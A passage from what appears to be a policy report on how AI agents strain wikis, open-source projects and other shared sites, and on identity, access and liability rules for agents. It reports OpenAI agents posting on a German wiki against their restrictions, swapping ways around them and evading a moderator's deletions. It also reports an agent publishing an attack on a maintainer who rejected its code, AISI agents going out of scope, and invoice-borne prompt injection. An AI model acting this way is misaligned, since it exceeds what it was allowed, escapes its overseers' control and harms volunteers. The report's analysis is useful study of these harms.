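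Reports of misuse have the same problem. Anthropic writes that the cases it published in 2026 "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable ones it found. A separate Anthropic study examined 832 banned accounts. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* notes that the study included only accounts the company had enough detail about. As with fraud reports that mention AI, a rise in the number of cases could result from better detection alone.

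The AISI incident is the exception, because the institute counted all 122 runs. Agents went out of scope in 8% of them, though with so few runs the underlying rate could be from about 4% to 15%. That rate applies to agents with a hacking task, internet access and no safety filters. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT. A rate a hundred times lower than AISI's would still mean about 800 incidents per million runs, but most runs don't involve hacking tasks.

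Developers could supply the missing totals even if the law doesn't require it. For each incident they disclose, they could publish the number of comparable runs, the kind of task, and which safeguards were on. They would also need to say how many of those runs anyone had checked, because an unchecked run can't be counted as incident-free.

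## The strain on wikis, open-source projects and other shared sites

Agents can damage a shared site without attacking it. Machines may fetch more pages than the host can afford to serve, volunteers may receive more contributions than they can check, and readers may stop visiting because they get their answers elsewhere. Agents can also use a site as free infrastructure for work unrelated to the site's purpose. Only some of this damage clearly comes from agents, since crawlers cause much of the load and people using chatbots write many of the worthless contributions.

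### Paying for machines to read

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported in its April 2025 post *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth it used for images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of bots. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, where they cost little to serve. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which cost more because they have to come from the main data centres. Bots made up about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, so on average a bot's page view caused at least 3.4 times as much of that traffic as a person's.

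In slides from July 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation complained that some crawlers ignored its rules and got around its rate limits. It also noted that several teams at one company may take the same data. Having only a few large companies to bargain with is less of an advantage if they don't know what their own teams download.

In May 2026, aggressive scrapers began to overwhelm the Wikidata Query Service, which lets anyone search Wikimedia's free database of facts. The engineers' public record, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), dates the start to 7 May. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old.

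Wikimedia's own safeguards made the problem worse. The overloaded service began rejecting requests, including those from the program that updates its data. As the data became outdated, another safeguard slowed requests to the Wikidata website itself. As in Lichfield's fictional cascade, automatic reactions set one another off, but here they stayed within Wikimedia's systems.

Engineers limited the heaviest users on Friday 8 May, but the outage lasted through the weekend. They had identified those users from a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites, and the sample had missed a scraper. On Monday they found the scraper in the service's own logs and restricted it, after which timeouts returned to their usual level. A scraper that sent 1,280 very demanding queries would appear only about ten times in a sample of this kind, so counting requests can be a poor way to find the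 cause of an overload.

In October, Wikimedia said that agents it believes OpenAI operated had made millions of automated requests to its projects and hundreds of thousands of queries to the query service. Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* that this traffic may have contributed to the May outage. The engineers did not name an operator in their record. How much load the queries added depends largely on when the agents sent them. For example, 300,000 queries would average about one a minute over six months, but about 50 a minute over the four days of the outage.

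The service was also fragile. It had slowed in November 2025, when staff at first saw no "blatantly abusive traffic", according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025). The Signpost (2026), the Wikipedia editors' newspaper, describes years of slowed growth at Wikidata and a plan to move it to a new query engine by summer 2027. A more robust engine might have handled the same scraping.

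### Reports and papers that somebody has to check

A small team maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. From 2019, the project paid people who reported security flaws, until its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026. He wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the project had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, but that the share of reports describing a real flaw had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025.

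Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour or more. At 90 minutes of combined work per report, the team spent about 10 hours for each real flaw when 15% of reports were genuine, and 30 hours when 5% were.

AI may not explain the whole drop. In mid-2025 Stenberg judged about a fifth of reports to be AI "slop", but only about 6% of the rest were genuine. Some of the other reporters may have used AI less obviously, though the prospect of payment also attracts amateurs who don't use AI.

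Most of these reports seem to have come from people using AI rather than from agents acting on their own. The break-even formula for fraud also applies here: if a reward is worth $1,000 and a report costs 50 cents to produce, one success in 2,000 covers the cost. Ending the rewards removed that motive, but it also gave skilled researchers less reason to look at curl.

By April 2026, Stenberg was reporting less slop, but the project was receiving so many security reports, many of them good, that he spent hours on them every day. Better AI had made the reports more useful without reducing the work of checking them.

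Other projects have restricted who can contribute. In January 2026 tldraw, which makes drawing software, began automatically closing code contributions from outsiders. The following month GitHub let projects switch off code contributions or accept them only from approved collaborators. These limits are easy to enforce because nobody has to work out whether a contributor is an agent. But they exclude human newcomers, some of whom would have become maintainers.

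Academic reviewers have a similar problem. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 edition, compared with about 800 for the two previous editions. The programme committee wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions rose even though the committee had limited authors to five each and required a video of an author explaining each paper, which should have discouraged some people.

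These papers have named human authors, so this is again a case of people using AI. Many of the extra papers may be correct and worth publishing, unlike most of the reports curl received in 2025, but reviewers have to read them either way. If each paper needs three reviews, 865 more papers mean about 2,600 more reviews.

### Readers who no longer visit

Wikipedia finds its editors and donors among its readers. *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026) describes an exchange with search engines that once benefited both sides and then became lopsided. Search engines used Wikipedia's text and sent readers back to it, but a chatbot that answers from the same text may not send any.

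In October 2025, Wikimedia reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024. It blamed AI answers and young people's preference for social video. The figure depends on how well Wikimedia can tell people from bots. It had just discovered that much of an apparent surge in readers in May and June 2025 came from bots disguised as people. If undetected bots had also inflated the 2024 figures, the real fall in human views would be smaller.

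Comparisons between articles are better evidence about AI's role. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu et al., 2025) grouped articles by whether ChatGPT could largely reproduce their content. Among new, popular articles, views and edits both fell more for those it could reproduce. Social video would explain this difference only if it also drew more people away from those same articles.

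Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, has lost far more activity. Its users asked more than 200,000 questions a month at the peak in 2014, just over 100,000 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025. Nearly half of the fall came before ChatGPT. Strict moderation put off some newcomers, and the site already had answers to many common questions. But the monthly count took eight years to halve, then fell by about 96% in the next three.

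*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow by comparing the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early version was less useful. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to these sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. Strict moderation can't easily explain such a sudden relative decline, because it had been in place for years.

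Most of this evidence concerns chatbots and AI summaries, and some of it predates the spread of agents. Coding agents could add to the loss, because a programmer whose agent fixes an error has no question to ask. Most readers never edit or donate, so losing one doesn't always hurt a site. But human visits cost a site little and occasionally bring in edits or donations, while machine visits are expensive and bring in very little. A commentary in Internet Policy Review describes Wikipedia as an "involuntary data centre for Big Tech" (*Mining the commons*).

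### DseWiki and its moderator

DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. tbreak (2026) reports that agents first tried to edit it and related wikis on 11 May 2026 and first succeeded on 24 May. Over about six weeks, agents posted some 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The number of agents is unknown because one agent could use several names.

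The site's moderator noticed the spam on 2 June. Two weeks later, agents were making thousands of edits a week. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time, for a total of tens of hours. For several days in June, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. Some agents detected the deletions and set up backup pages. The edits stopped on 22 June, but the moderator needed five more weeks to finish cleaning up.

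The owner of a wiki that gets two edits a year would have had little reason to add spam protection. Many old sites are probably in the same position.

Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found the messages in late August. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, lists their reasons for suspecting OpenAI. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to the company, the tasks resembled tests that AI developers use, and OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site afterwards. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Anyone can choose a name, and Azure has many other customers, so these clues are much stronger together than separately. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own.

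The agents shared answers to their tasks and ways around their restrictions. The researchers think OpenAI had given them hard research questions and let them read the web but not post on it. They inferred this from the messages alone, since only OpenAI has the records of the agents' reasoning.

OpenAI called the incident misalignment, meaning that the agents had failed to follow human intentions, and compared it to cases it had already disclosed. It also said the industry had no standard for disclosing such events (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The company promised to publish a reporting framework within weeks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks before it became public.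 OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and disputed an outside expert's view that the agents' tampering with the site amounted to attempted hacking.

OpenAI had not contacted Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, by 9 September. Leitner said it was important not to blame the AI, because responsibility lay "with the people and organizations behind it" (Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*).

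The moderator's fifty hours, at $30 an hour, would come to $1,500, a small loss for a company. OpenAI says its review of its agents' activity costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). A volunteer who finds thousands of strange messages on a wiki can't pay for even an hour of such a review.

### The search for other sites

Within days of the first report, volunteers were searching the web for the same odd names and phrases. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, counted 18 more sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that a third group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Most investigators found the same core set of sites, so these counts can't be added.

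Much of this is unconfirmed. Reuters could not verify each site, and the volunteers usually could not tell which company's agents had left the messages. Most of the finds are only a handful of posts, though agents made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). By 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

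Wikimedia did its own search and published a list of edits it attributes to OpenAI's agents. Almost all were tests in "sandbox" areas, where editors can practise without changing an article, and general readers would not have seen any of the edits. A few changed the settings of a citation tool and may have been malicious. Some agents left notes about their tasks on a public notepad that Wikimedia hosts, but Bot Mutiny reports that Wikimedia found no evidence of coordination. Agents left traces on many sites, but DseWiki is the only one where anyone has documented thousands of messages between them.

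### An agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project's maintainers want a person to understand and answer for every contribution, and they had reserved this simple task for people learning how to contribute.

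The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and of guarding his own position. It had searched his past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy and speculated about his motives. The agent later apologised. Shambaugh described the case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He was less worried about his own reputation than about what such a post could do to someone with more to hide.

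The agent's operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said that nobody had told the agent to write the attack. Even if that is true, the operator still shaped the attack, because the agent's standing instructions encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not back down. Gizmodo describes a milder case in which an agent complained publicly after Wikipedia's editors banned it. That agent's operator admitted that he "might have suggested" writing about the experience.

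The one confirmed attack suggests a risk to maintainers that the curl figures don't include, though it can't show how often agents retaliate. A maintainer who rejects bad code normally loses only the time it took to read it. If a rejection might also bring a public attack, volunteers have another reason to accept doubtful code or to quit.

### Work that agents do for the commons

The same abilities can save volunteers work. In autumn 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. Stenberg praised those reports even as he continued to complain about slop. Rogers knew enough to choose good tools and weed out bad findings, unlike many people who sent reports for a reward.

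In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for faults in the open-source Firefox browser and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, its developer. Of these, 22 described security flaws and 90 described ordinary bugs, so reading them wasted little of Mozilla's time. Anthropic has an interest in publicising such results, but Mozilla confirmed the flaws. The two worked closely together, so the result doesn't show what would happen if many people with no ties to Mozilla used agents to search Firefox for faults.

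Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 contributions made to 157 open-source projects with the help of Claude Code. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91% of similar contributions made without it. They took about 55% of the accepted Claude Code contributions without changes. The study covers only contributors who disclosed the agent's help, and they may be more careful than average. The acceptance rate also doesn't measure how much time maintainers spent on each contribution.

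Wikipedia has used bots against vandalism since long before language models. ClueBot NG, which started in 2010, uses machine learning to spot vandalism and undo it. Its operators set it to wrongly undo no more than 0.1% of good edits, and at that setting it catches about 40% of vandalism. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) found that malicious edits stayed up about twice as long when the bot was offline. Human editors still caught most of them eventually.

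Another conventional program, InternetArchiveBot, had replaced about six million dead links on Wikipedia with archived copies by 2018. Both bots show that large-scale automated editing can help a wiki, though neither is an agent in the modern sense. Each does one narrow job, and editors can check and reverse its work. Wikipedia also requires operators to disclose their bots and get approval for them. Greig reports that nobody followed those rules for the edits attributed to OpenAI's agents.

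Translation has a worse record, at least in small languages. In a 2025 article for MIT Technology Review, Jacob Judah reported that volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The figures come from only a few editors, and older translation software produced many of the articles. But a small community may have nobody to correct the errors, and developers may later train models on the faulty text.

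*The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026) reports that Wikimedia has chosen to use AI mainly to support editors and readers, not to generate new content. In August 2025, Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule that lets them nominate suspected AI-generated articles for rapid deletion, according to *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*.

### Volume and interaction

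Scrapers would have overloaded the query service just as badly if none of them had known about the others. Bug reports sent to curl and papers submitted to STOC also do damage through their total volume, though each sender acts alone. Experiments with groups of agents add little in these cases. A host mainly needs to know how many requests or contributions will arrive and how much work each takes to handle.

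On DseWiki, by contrast, interaction was the purpose. A message board is useless to an agent alone on it and becomes more useful as others join. This may help explain why edits rose so sharply in June, when the agents began to address one another. OpenAI may also have started more agents that month. It could distinguish between these explanations by publishing how many agents were running each day, or by giving the same tasks to agents that can't see one another's posts and counting how many still try to write to outside sites.

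Agents can also converge on a site without communicating if their operator gives many of them the same question. This could explain why the US Department of Education received so many requests and why agents visited one address at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. An operator could prevent much of that load by saving each page once and sharing the copy among its agents.

A cap on requests helps a site whether or not its visitors are coordinated. It does much less to stop agents from leaving each other messages, since few sites would set a limit low enough to block 30 edits over two months. The chemistry teacher would have had to read the edits to know anything was wrong.

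## Identity checks, access rules and liability for agents

A filter inside an agent protects that agent's user, but not the teacher whose wiki the agent edits. Other measures would apply to agents in general, covering how they identify themselves, when sites may refuse or charge them, who bears the loss when a fraudster deceives an agent, and who must report the harm agents do. There is much more evidence on how many companies have adopted such measures than on whether the measures reduce harm.

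### How an agent signs its requests

The leading identity scheme, Web Bot Auth, is a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical rules. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the September version, and TinyFish, a web-automation company, explains how a site checks a signature. The process has four steps:

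1. The operator creates a secret key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. Before each request, the operator's software writes a short text. According to IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), this must include the address of the site or page, the times when the signature begins and expires, an identifier for the key, and a label for the scheme. The software uses the secret key to compute a signature for this text.
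3. The request carries the signature, a list of what it covers and, usually, a pointer to the public key.
4. The site rebuilds the text from the request it received, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A signature made for one shop fails at another because the address is different. A valid signature identifies which operator's key signed the request. It doesn't show whether a language model is involved, since an ordinary script can use the same credentials, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out. It also doesn't show whether the agent is doing what its user wants, because a hijacked agent's requests carry valid signatures too.

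Even so, if OpenAI's software had signed every request and the German wiki had checked the signatures, the moderator could have complained to the company in June, long before volunteers traced the agents. But a neglected wiki is unlikely to check signatures unless its hosting company does so automatically.

A shop may also want to know whom an agent is acting for. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a draft proposal for "dual-identity credentials", which bind an agent to the person or organisation that owns it and leave an audit trail. An airline could then check that a passenger had sent the agent booking in their name.

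### Proposals for tracing, steering and undoing

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider set of systems outside the agents, much as roads have traffic lights as well as trained drivers. The paper is a research agenda that argues for these systems but does not test them.

One proposal for attributing actions is to link each agent to a legally responsible person or company, give each running copy an ID, and attach certificates covering details such as which tools it can use. The link need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it only for a legal claim, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations. But a leak of those names, or even the threat of one, could deter whistleblowers. Attackers could also steal an agent's ID, or use leaked activity records to learn which sites a wealthy user's agent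 visits and plant prompt injections there.

A certificate's reliability depends on its issuer. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often failed to check them. Sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

A service could give agents a separate interface, called an "agent channel". If a self-copying prompt injection began to spread, the service could shut off that channel while people carried on using the site. This would reduce the number of other agents that each hijacked agent reaches (n in the earlier outbreak formula). The measure would fail if many agents kept using the human interface, so Chan and colleagues suggest making the agent channel faster and less restricted.

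They also propose "commitment devices", such as money held in escrow, that let agents make binding promises. The 1,000 users of the overloaded archive could each put down a deposit that they would lose if their agents downloaded too much. The same device would also help sellers' agents keep to an agreement to charge high prices, so its value depends on who makes the promise and whom it harms.

Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, which would undo harmful actions by agents. Banks already reverse some fraudulent payments, and a messaging service could withdraw a hostile message before more agents read it. However, a rollback cannot undo the theft of a medical record. Easy reversals could also make users and developers careless, because others would bear the losses from their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest charging users an insurance premium for access to rollbacks.

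### Why most agents remain anonymous

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 prominent agents. Seven published a stable name and the network addresses they used, six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, now signs requests by default, and the network companies Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai verify signatures. Lumar nevertheless calls the signing scheme "niche on the open web". Arkose similarly found that nearly all legitimate agent sessions carried no verified identity.

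Operators have a reason not to identify their agents, because declared agents are easier to block, while one that looks like Chrome often gets through. A site can also show agents a different page from the one it shows people, a practice called cloaking. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) concludes that declaring oneself an agent remains a liability until agents can prove their identity. Proof alone won't remove the danger, because it would let a hostile site identify agents with certainty. Operators will probably sign their agents' requests when enough sites offer signed agents benefits such as higher limits or access to the checkout.

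Signing is technically easy, but a small operator has a harder time becoming known. A valid signature from a stranger proves only that the stranger controls a certain key. Many sites will therefore rely on a list of approved operators, such as the one Cloudflare keeps for bots. OpenAI can easily get onto every important list. Somebody who runs a personal agent at home may not be on any, and could be blocked for being unknown without having done anything wrong.

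### Exclusion files, puzzles, decoys and charges

The oldest access rule is robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the pages that automated programs should not fetch. Nothing enforces it, but *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) says that most scrapers still respect it. But *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), a Duke University study that followed 130 self-declared bots for 40 days, found that bots complied less often as the rules became stricter, and that some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

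It is unclear whether robots.txt should apply to an agent doing a task for a user, since a person's browser ignores the file. For 16 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, the developers had published no clear statement on robots.txt or on how the agent accesses sites.

A proof-of-work gate makes each visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before it sees the page. With Anubis, the best-known one, the computer must find a number that produces a code starting with a set number of zeros. Finding four zeros in base 16 takes 16⁴, or 65,536, guesses on average. One person hardly notices the delay, but a crawler that has to solve a puzzle for every page uses a significant amount of computing time.

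In 2025 the GNOME free-software project installed Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before it can open a site. Only about 3% of the 81,000 requests made over two and a half hours passed. Most of the rest probably came from crawlers, though some may have come from people with old browsers or scripts switched off. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated that a computer making two million guesses a second could unlock all 11,508 sites then known to use Anubis in about six minutes. Anubis seems to have worked because most crawlers didn't attempt the puzzle, and within months the code-hosting site Codeberg reported crawlers that did. An agent that operates an ordinary browser would solve the puzzle automatically, so this kind of check is a better defence against crawlers than against agents.

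Decoy pages are meant to waste a crawler's time. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, launched in 2025, leads crawlers that ignore a site's no-crawl instructions through links to machine-written pages that human visitors don't see. Anything that follows several of these links is probably a bot, so the tool also helps identify crawlers. Cloudflare published no figures at launch on how much scraping it prevented. Decoy pages could also mislead the user of a legitimate agent that reads them, and Cloudflare says it fills them with real scientific facts for this reason.

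Charging per visit best fits the economics of the commons. In the archive example, a $10 charge would make the user bear the full cost of a download that saves only $1, so the download would no longer be worthwhile. In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing a system that sends a crawler a price instead of the page, and the crawler can either pay or leave. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a file in which a site could set terms of consent and payment for agents. Pattison and colleagues think agents will make small charges more practical, because an agent can judge whether an article is worth two cents so the user doesn't have to.

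There are no good public measurements of whether charging agents for access reduces the load on sites. Charging also requires sites to identify agents, since one posing as Chrome won't be charged. A flat price per page wouldn't match the costs of a site like Wikipedia, where an obscure page costs more to serve than a popular one.

All these measures can harm people who cause little of the damage. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that in a single year, sites had put more than a quarter of the most important sources in one large web dataset off limits to AI crawlers, and warned that this would also affect academic research. In August 2025 Reddit restricted the Internet Archive's access because AI companies had been taking Reddit's posts from the archive. Reddit's posts may now be missing from the historical record. Access checks that require scripts shut out some older devices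 and text browsers. A ban on agents could take away the easiest way for a blind person to use an online shop with badly labelled buttons.

### A right to refuse and a right to send

Site operators have good reasons to want the right to refuse agents. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person making the same request, and a host can't control its costs unless it can turn visitors away. Agents also don't look at advertisements, and a hijacked agent can do damage inside a customer's account. Some sites, such as a forum for bereaved parents, may reasonably want only people.

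Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. They see the agent as a tool, like a browser, that gains nothing for itself. Agents would have to identify themselves as authorised, though not necessarily name their users. Sites would have to disclose whom they block, and could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, using the mildest measure that works. Server load, fraud and the protection of human-only spaces would count as good reasons, but protecting a company from competition would not, and protecting its advertising might not either.

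*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that large platforms benefit when it is hard to leave, because each user who stays makes the service more valuable to the others. They therefore have little reason to make their data easy to move. An agent can copy a user's contacts or listings from one service to another through the ordinary web page, even if the platform offers no official way to do it. If platforms can ban outside agents and offer their own, they can prevent these transfers.

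The comparison with a browser is the weakest part of the case. The company behind an agent gains subscriptions, data and influence over where people shop, even if the agent itself gains nothing. Agents can also open 20 times as many pages as a user would, or follow instructions from a stranger's comment, which browsers don't do. Marro and Torr acknowledge the security risks. They also argue that a sufficiently advanced agent can do anything on a screen that a person can, which would mean that bans mainly stop agents that identify themselves.

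The two positions differ mainly over large commercial platforms, especially those that sell their own agents. They are closer on volunteer-run sites. Pattison and colleagues would let a wiki limit agents that overload it, and would not protect training crawlers, which they say still cause most of the load. Their principle also would not cover OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, which were working through test questions rather than doing tasks for users.

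### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon is one of those platforms, and its dispute with the AI company Perplexity is the leading court case. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Amazon objected that the assistant didn't identify itself. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it blocked Comet in August 2025 and that Perplexity got around the block within 24 hours. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how Comet identifies itself.

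Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued, but the order never took full effect, and a federal appeals court cancelled it on 4 August. Smith (2026) wrote for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. Under Amazon's reading of the law, ordinary customers could also have committed a crime by using Comet.

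The ruling is narrow. It relies on evidence that Perplexity's own servers never contacted Amazon's, so it may not protect agents that run entirely in their operator's data centre. Smith also wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. The court let the ruling stand in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

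Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. This could matter a great deal if the disputed statement concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, because Smith explicitly left open the possibility of a different result on different facts.

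Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse the evening before. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant altogether. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. The block shows that a large company can refuse agents without winning in court, at least for a while, but a volunteer who runs a wiki doesn't have Amazon's engineers or lawyers.

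### Who pays for the hijacked invoice

Suppose the small firm's agent in RUSI's example reads an invoice containing hidden text that makes it pay £900 to a fraudster instead of a supplier. British law offers two ways to get the money back, but neither clearly applies.

The Payment Services Regulations 2017 require a bank to refund an unauthorised payment promptly. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, but the payer can consent in advance without approving each payment. The bank will therefore argue that the owner consented when setting up the agent. The owner can reply that they gave the agent permission to pay a supplier, not whoever a hidden message named. That reply is stronger if the agent was only supposed to pay known suppliers at verified account numbers than if it could choose where to send money. The rules don't make clear how far such consent extends.

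If the payment was authorised, the firm can try the reimbursement scheme for authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks a victim into sending money. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most such losses for consumers, charities and very small firms, with the sending and receiving banks usually splitting the cost. The sending bank can deduct up to £100, so a successful claim would return at least £800. But the rules require that somebody manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software and the owner never saw the message.

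The firm could argue that deceiving its agent amounts to deceiving the firm, as deceiving its bookkeeper would. That seems reasonable, but it isn't in the rules. RUSI concludes that such a payment may be too "authorised" for one set of protections and involve too little human action for the other. The firm could then lose the whole £900, though it would have recovered most of the money if the owner had fallen for the same invoice.

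American law is clearer than British law here but harsher on the firm, which would probably bear the loss. The federal rules that protect people from unauthorised electronic transfers cover only personal accounts. Business transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, under which the firm generally pays even for a transfer it didn't authorise if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the firm had agreed to.

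A fair rule would also take account of who can prevent the loss most cheaply. If a fraudster diverts one invoice in 10,000, the expected loss is 9 pence per £900 invoice. If one invoice in 100 contains new bank details and a phone call to check them costs £5 in staff time, the calls cost an average of 5 pence per invoice, so the firm should make them. But the firm can't make the model harder to hijack. Its developer can, and would have a reason to if it shared the loss. The record of customers' instructions that the six banks want would help show whether the agent, the firm or the bank had failed.

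### Who has to be told

A few laws require AI developers to report serious incidents, but they set a high threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside testing and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, such as grave harm to health, property or critical infrastructure.

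Thousands of messages on a German wiki would probably fall below both thresholds. European data protection law requires notice of many smaller breaches, but usually the organisation that held the data must tell the authorities, and a company whose agents broke in may not have to. Reporting to a government office also doesn't give a wiki's moderator someone to contact.

In September, OpenAI voluntarily promised to publish a framework for reporting such incidents. Its plan for faster internal alerts after the Hugging Face breach was also voluntary. A company that writes its own framework also decides what counts as an incident, which matters when most of the evidence is in its private records.

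The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, goes a little further. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Meta's absence is a large gap because so much agent traffic comes from Muse.

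Chan and colleagues propose also collecting reports from the people and agents affected. These would be especially useful for agents that run on home computers, where no company can monitor them. A confidential reporting system like the one in aviation might persuade companies to admit mistakes, although holding them accountable would probably still require government action. Whoever ran the system would also need to filter out false reports, which agents could produce as easily as the bug reports that overwhelmed curl.
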